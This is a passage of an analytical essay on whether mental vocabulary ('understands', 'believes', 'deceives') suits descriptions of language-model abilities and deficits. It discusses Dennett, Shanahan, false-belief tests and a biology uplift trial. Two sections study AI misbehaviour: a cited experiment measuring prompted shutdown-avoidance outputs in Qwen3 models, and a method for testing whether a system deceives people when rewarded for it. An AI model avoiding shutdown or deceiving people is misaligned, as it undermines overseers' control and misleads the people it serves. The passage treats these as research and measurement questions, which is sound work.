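The claim that the models *couldn't* help would be much harder to justify. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models might have almost doubled the completion rate. Because so few people can finish without help, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

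The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks. It succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, against 55.3% for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a more than twofold improvement.

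The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on novices who had those models for those weeks, but it is little evidence about people with more training or more time. It also used models from mid-2025, so relying on it for a model released in late 2026 would require a separate argument that the newer model gives novices no more help.

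## What is gained and lost by dropping mental words

The researchers who ran the biology trial counted how many novices finished with and without language models, so they didn't have to decide whether the models understood virology. Some writers think people should avoid mental words for AI systems where possible, while others think these words convey information that would be hard to express without them.

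### Renaming the parts

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, he says that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott says the researcher should instead call the program's main loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

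The essay *Truly Part of You* describes the same test on a program meant to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. The program stores a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which could just as well represent "happiness is a noun".

Renaming resembles Ramsey's method of replacing terms with variables, since what is left has to identify the part by what it does. The adding machine with three switches passes this test. If we rename "remembering a one" G7, G7 is still the state that follows an overflow in the units column and raises the tens figure. A deficit report can fail the test as the happiness program does. "The model lacks G0034" doesn't help anyone predict a wrong answer, but "its answer is ten too low whenever the units digits total ten or more" is as useful after renaming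 as before, because it contains no suggestive name to replace.

The renaming test is harsher on reports than on programs, however. A program contains only what its programmer put there, but people who read a report already know a lot about the words in it. If a doctor's note said "G12" instead of "fever", it would be useless to a nurse, though the original was informative. So the test shows only that the information in "does not understand" comes from what readers know about understanding, most of which they learned from people, not that the phrase is empty.

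### Expectations that don't carry over

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. He advises speakers to repeatedly remind themselves how the models, and the systems around them, actually work. In the 2024 version, he adds that users and developers may otherwise expect human-level performance on tasks where a system can't match people. The reversal curse is a good example. If we say that GPT-4 knows Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, listeners will expect it to name her son when given her name, which it couldn't do. Saying that it answers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked for Tom Cruise's mother creates no such expectation.

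In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that he prefers to ask how people use words, or should use them, and that readers have wrongly taken him for a reductionist who claims language models are "just" machinery. He adds that a language model, strictly speaking, does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot, so a speaker who says that "the model" believes something should make clear whether she means the model itself or the larger system.

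Mental words may also affect what researchers look for. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of papers and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but argue that the terms bring in assumptions, such as the idea that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks designed for people. A tester who assumes this could easily miss a deficit that people don't have.

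Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, keeps some of the suspect terms but redefines them. "Instrumental convergence" is the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will adopt similar intermediate strategies, such as avoiding shutdown. In this paper, terms such as "shutdown avoidance" refer only to "clusters of outputs under a scoring rule". The experiment gave several Qwen3 models 76 scenarios. A short addition to the prompt either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or instructed it to be open and to comply when people overrode it. GPT-5.2 labelled the responses. For one 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it labelled 81.69% of responses as "convergence" with the first addition and 2.82% with the second.

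These figures hold whatever was going on inside Qwen3, which is a clear gain. But GPT-5.2's label definitions still depend on whether a response proposes or endorses deception, so mental words remain in the success condition. The redefinition also gives up a basis for prediction. People who hear that a system avoids shutdown expect it to do so in an untested seventy-seventh scenario, but a name for a cluster of scored outputs gives them no reason to expect this.

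### Dennett's defence of mental description

Daniel Dennett's case for mental words rests on their use in predicting what a system will do in new situations. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method called the *intentional stance*, in which one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

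In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, among other things, "You're coming home early?" and "Pick up a bottle of wine". Anyone who hears this can predict that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that someone will get out with a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could predict the same thing, but he would have to calculate every turn and near-collision. Dennett thinks the Martian would also miss something real, because many different routes and movements would have led to the same result.

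Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes a pattern real. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the rows mostly alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, it is shorter to state that rule and list the exceptions. On his account, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. His case for mental description can then be set out as follows:

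1. A description that is much shorter than the list of a system's responses, and still yields most of them, captures a real pattern.
2. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires do this for people, many animals and some machines, and they also predict responses to new situations.
3. So mental descriptions capture a real pattern that a list of responses misses.
4. Having beliefs consists in being reliably and extensively predictable in this way.
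5. So these systems really have beliefs.

Many people will accept step 3 and reject step 4, because a description can be useful without being true. Dennett himself recalls an electrician telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. This helped explain how to protect a water pump, but hardly anyone concludes from it that lightning has wants.

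Dennett replies that the stance must tell us something we didn't already know. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put. He also replies that belief comes in degrees. A thermostat's states could just as well be about the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it, until in practice only one does.

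The replies make a good case that the success of the stance is an objective matter, but they don't establish that belief requires nothing more than this success. For an hour, Block's lookup machine would be as predictable as a sensible person, yet Block argued that it would have no intelligence.

A tester doesn't need to settle that dispute, because step 3 is enough to make predictions. But step 3 doesn't show that the short description has to be mental. The sentence "It adds, then takes off ten whenever the units digits total ten or more" summarizes 8,100 answers without any mental words.

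The intentional stance also works least well when a system goes wrong. Its user starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises downward. Dennett says that when people deceive or contradict themselves, the stance doesn't clearly settle what they believe, just as nobody can draw the normal wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. For the model that drops the carry, the description "It wants to give the right sum and knows how to add" correctly predicts 55% of answers but leaves the rest unexplained, and the deficit is a pattern in those wrong answers.

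Dennett imagines two people interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but only one predicts that she will kill herself. He thinks both interpretations could do equally well over the long run, and that no deeper fact would then settle which one gave her real beliefs. This should worry anyone who tests for rare, dangerous acts, because two testers could likewise describe a system's goals in ways that fit its record equally well but disagree about whether it will commit such an act.

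### A false-belief story

Suppose a story says that Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves it to a cupboard before she returns. Asked which container Anna will open first to get the chocolate, a model answers "the cupboard". The right answer is the drawer, because Anna has a false belief about where the chocolate is. Here are three descriptions of the failure:

- *Mental description:* It assumes that everyone in a story knows where things are.
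- *Location rule:* Asked which container a character will open first, the model names the one that holds the object.
- *Last-mention rule:* Asked which container a character will open first, the model names the last one mentioned.

The mental description has 11 words and the two rules have 17 and 15, so the difference in length is small. Changing the story is more informative than comparing lengths.

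| Story | Correct answer | Mental description and location rule predict | Last-mention rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna goes out, and Ben moves the chocolate from the drawer to the cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| The same, but Ben phones Anna to tell her | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Anna stays but falls asleep, and Ben moves the chocolate from the drawer to the cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard |
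| Ben leaves the chocolate in the drawer but tells Anna that it is in the cupboard | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard |

Only the last story distinguishes between the descriptions. If the model reliably answers "cupboard" there, its correct answers are evidence against both the mental description and the location rule, but a model following the last-mention rule would give the same answers.

The mental description also applies to other questions. Suppose the first story continues with Anna opening the drawer, and the tester asks why. If the model assumes that Anna knows where the chocolate is, it should give a reason that has nothing to do with chocolate. Neither rule covers this question. The tester could add a rule for it, and more rules for what Anna will say or whether an empty drawer will surprise her, but the list would soon be much longer than the mental description.

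The mental description also has more chances to fail because it covers more questions. If the model explained that Anna expected to find the chocolate in the drawer, that would count against the mental description but not the location rule. A defender could reply that the model makes its assumption only when it predicts actions. One such amendment may be right, but Dennett thinks an interpretation is refuted when defending it requires one far-fetched belief after another. In his example, someone insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates.

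The common complaint that a model "does not understand false beliefs" predicts less than any of these descriptions. It implies that the model will do badly on the first story, but not that it will say "cupboard".

A description can drop the mental word about the model and still make the wider predictions of the mental description: "Its answers are those that would be right if every character knew where everything was." This sentence covers the question about why Anna opened the drawer, and the mental word it needs, "knew", applies to Anna and the other characters, not to the model. Saying that the model "assumes" this adds at most a claim about what causes the answers.

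### Mental words about the people in a task

The new sentence meets the weak demand but not the middle one, because it still uses a mental word about the characters. An answer key removes that word for the four stories in the table, but anyone who writes a fifth story still has to work out what Anna would believe in order to mark the answer.

"This model cannot persuade people" is similar. It ascribes no state of mind to the model, but to persuade people is to change what they believe or what they are willing to do. A tester can replace the change of mind with a measured outcome, such as the money that people donate to a charity. For a deficit report, one could assign people at random to talk to the system or to have no conversation, and compare the average amounts $\bar m$ that they give:

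$$\Delta = \bar m_{\text{system}} - \bar m_{\text{control}}$$

"It raises less than \$1 extra per person" is an exact claim that others can check. Money is also better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, since people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

The measure leaves out a good deal of what people mean by persuasion. Someone may donate to end an awkward conversation without changing her mind, or be completely convinced and have no money to give. The tester can't tell from the amount donated whether the system used sound arguments or invented facts, or whether donors still agree a month later. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the tester can say that the system doesn't raise donations under these conditions. Concluding that it couldn't persuade an employee to reveal a password would take much more evidence.

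Dropping the belief can also make results harder to extend to new cases. Dennett compares a "Free Lunch" sign at a restaurant in New York with the same sign in Tokyo. Counting the people who come in doesn't require mentioning what they think. But for predicting which other signs would work, and where, knowing what passers-by will take a sign to mean helps far more than knowing its colour or typeface. A tester can likewise attribute beliefs to a system when choosing new cases, then report only the counts.

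"Deceive" is harder to replace because it usually ascribes two states of mind, the deceived person's false belief and the deceiver's intention to cause it. Instead of referring to the person's belief, a tester can check whether the system's statements were false and whether people who heard them later gave more wrong answers than people who didn't. This test would miss anyone misled by true statements, such as a customer who is told that a shop "opens at nine" but not that it is closed today.

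The measure also leaves out the deceiver's side, so a system that repeats an old timetable could score as well as one that gives false times to make people miss their trains. As with the behavioural test for trying, the tester can vary the circumstances. If the system gives the wrong time only when its instructions reward it for a missed train, and the right time otherwise, an old timetable doesn't explain the error. The tester can report that difference without saying what the system intended.
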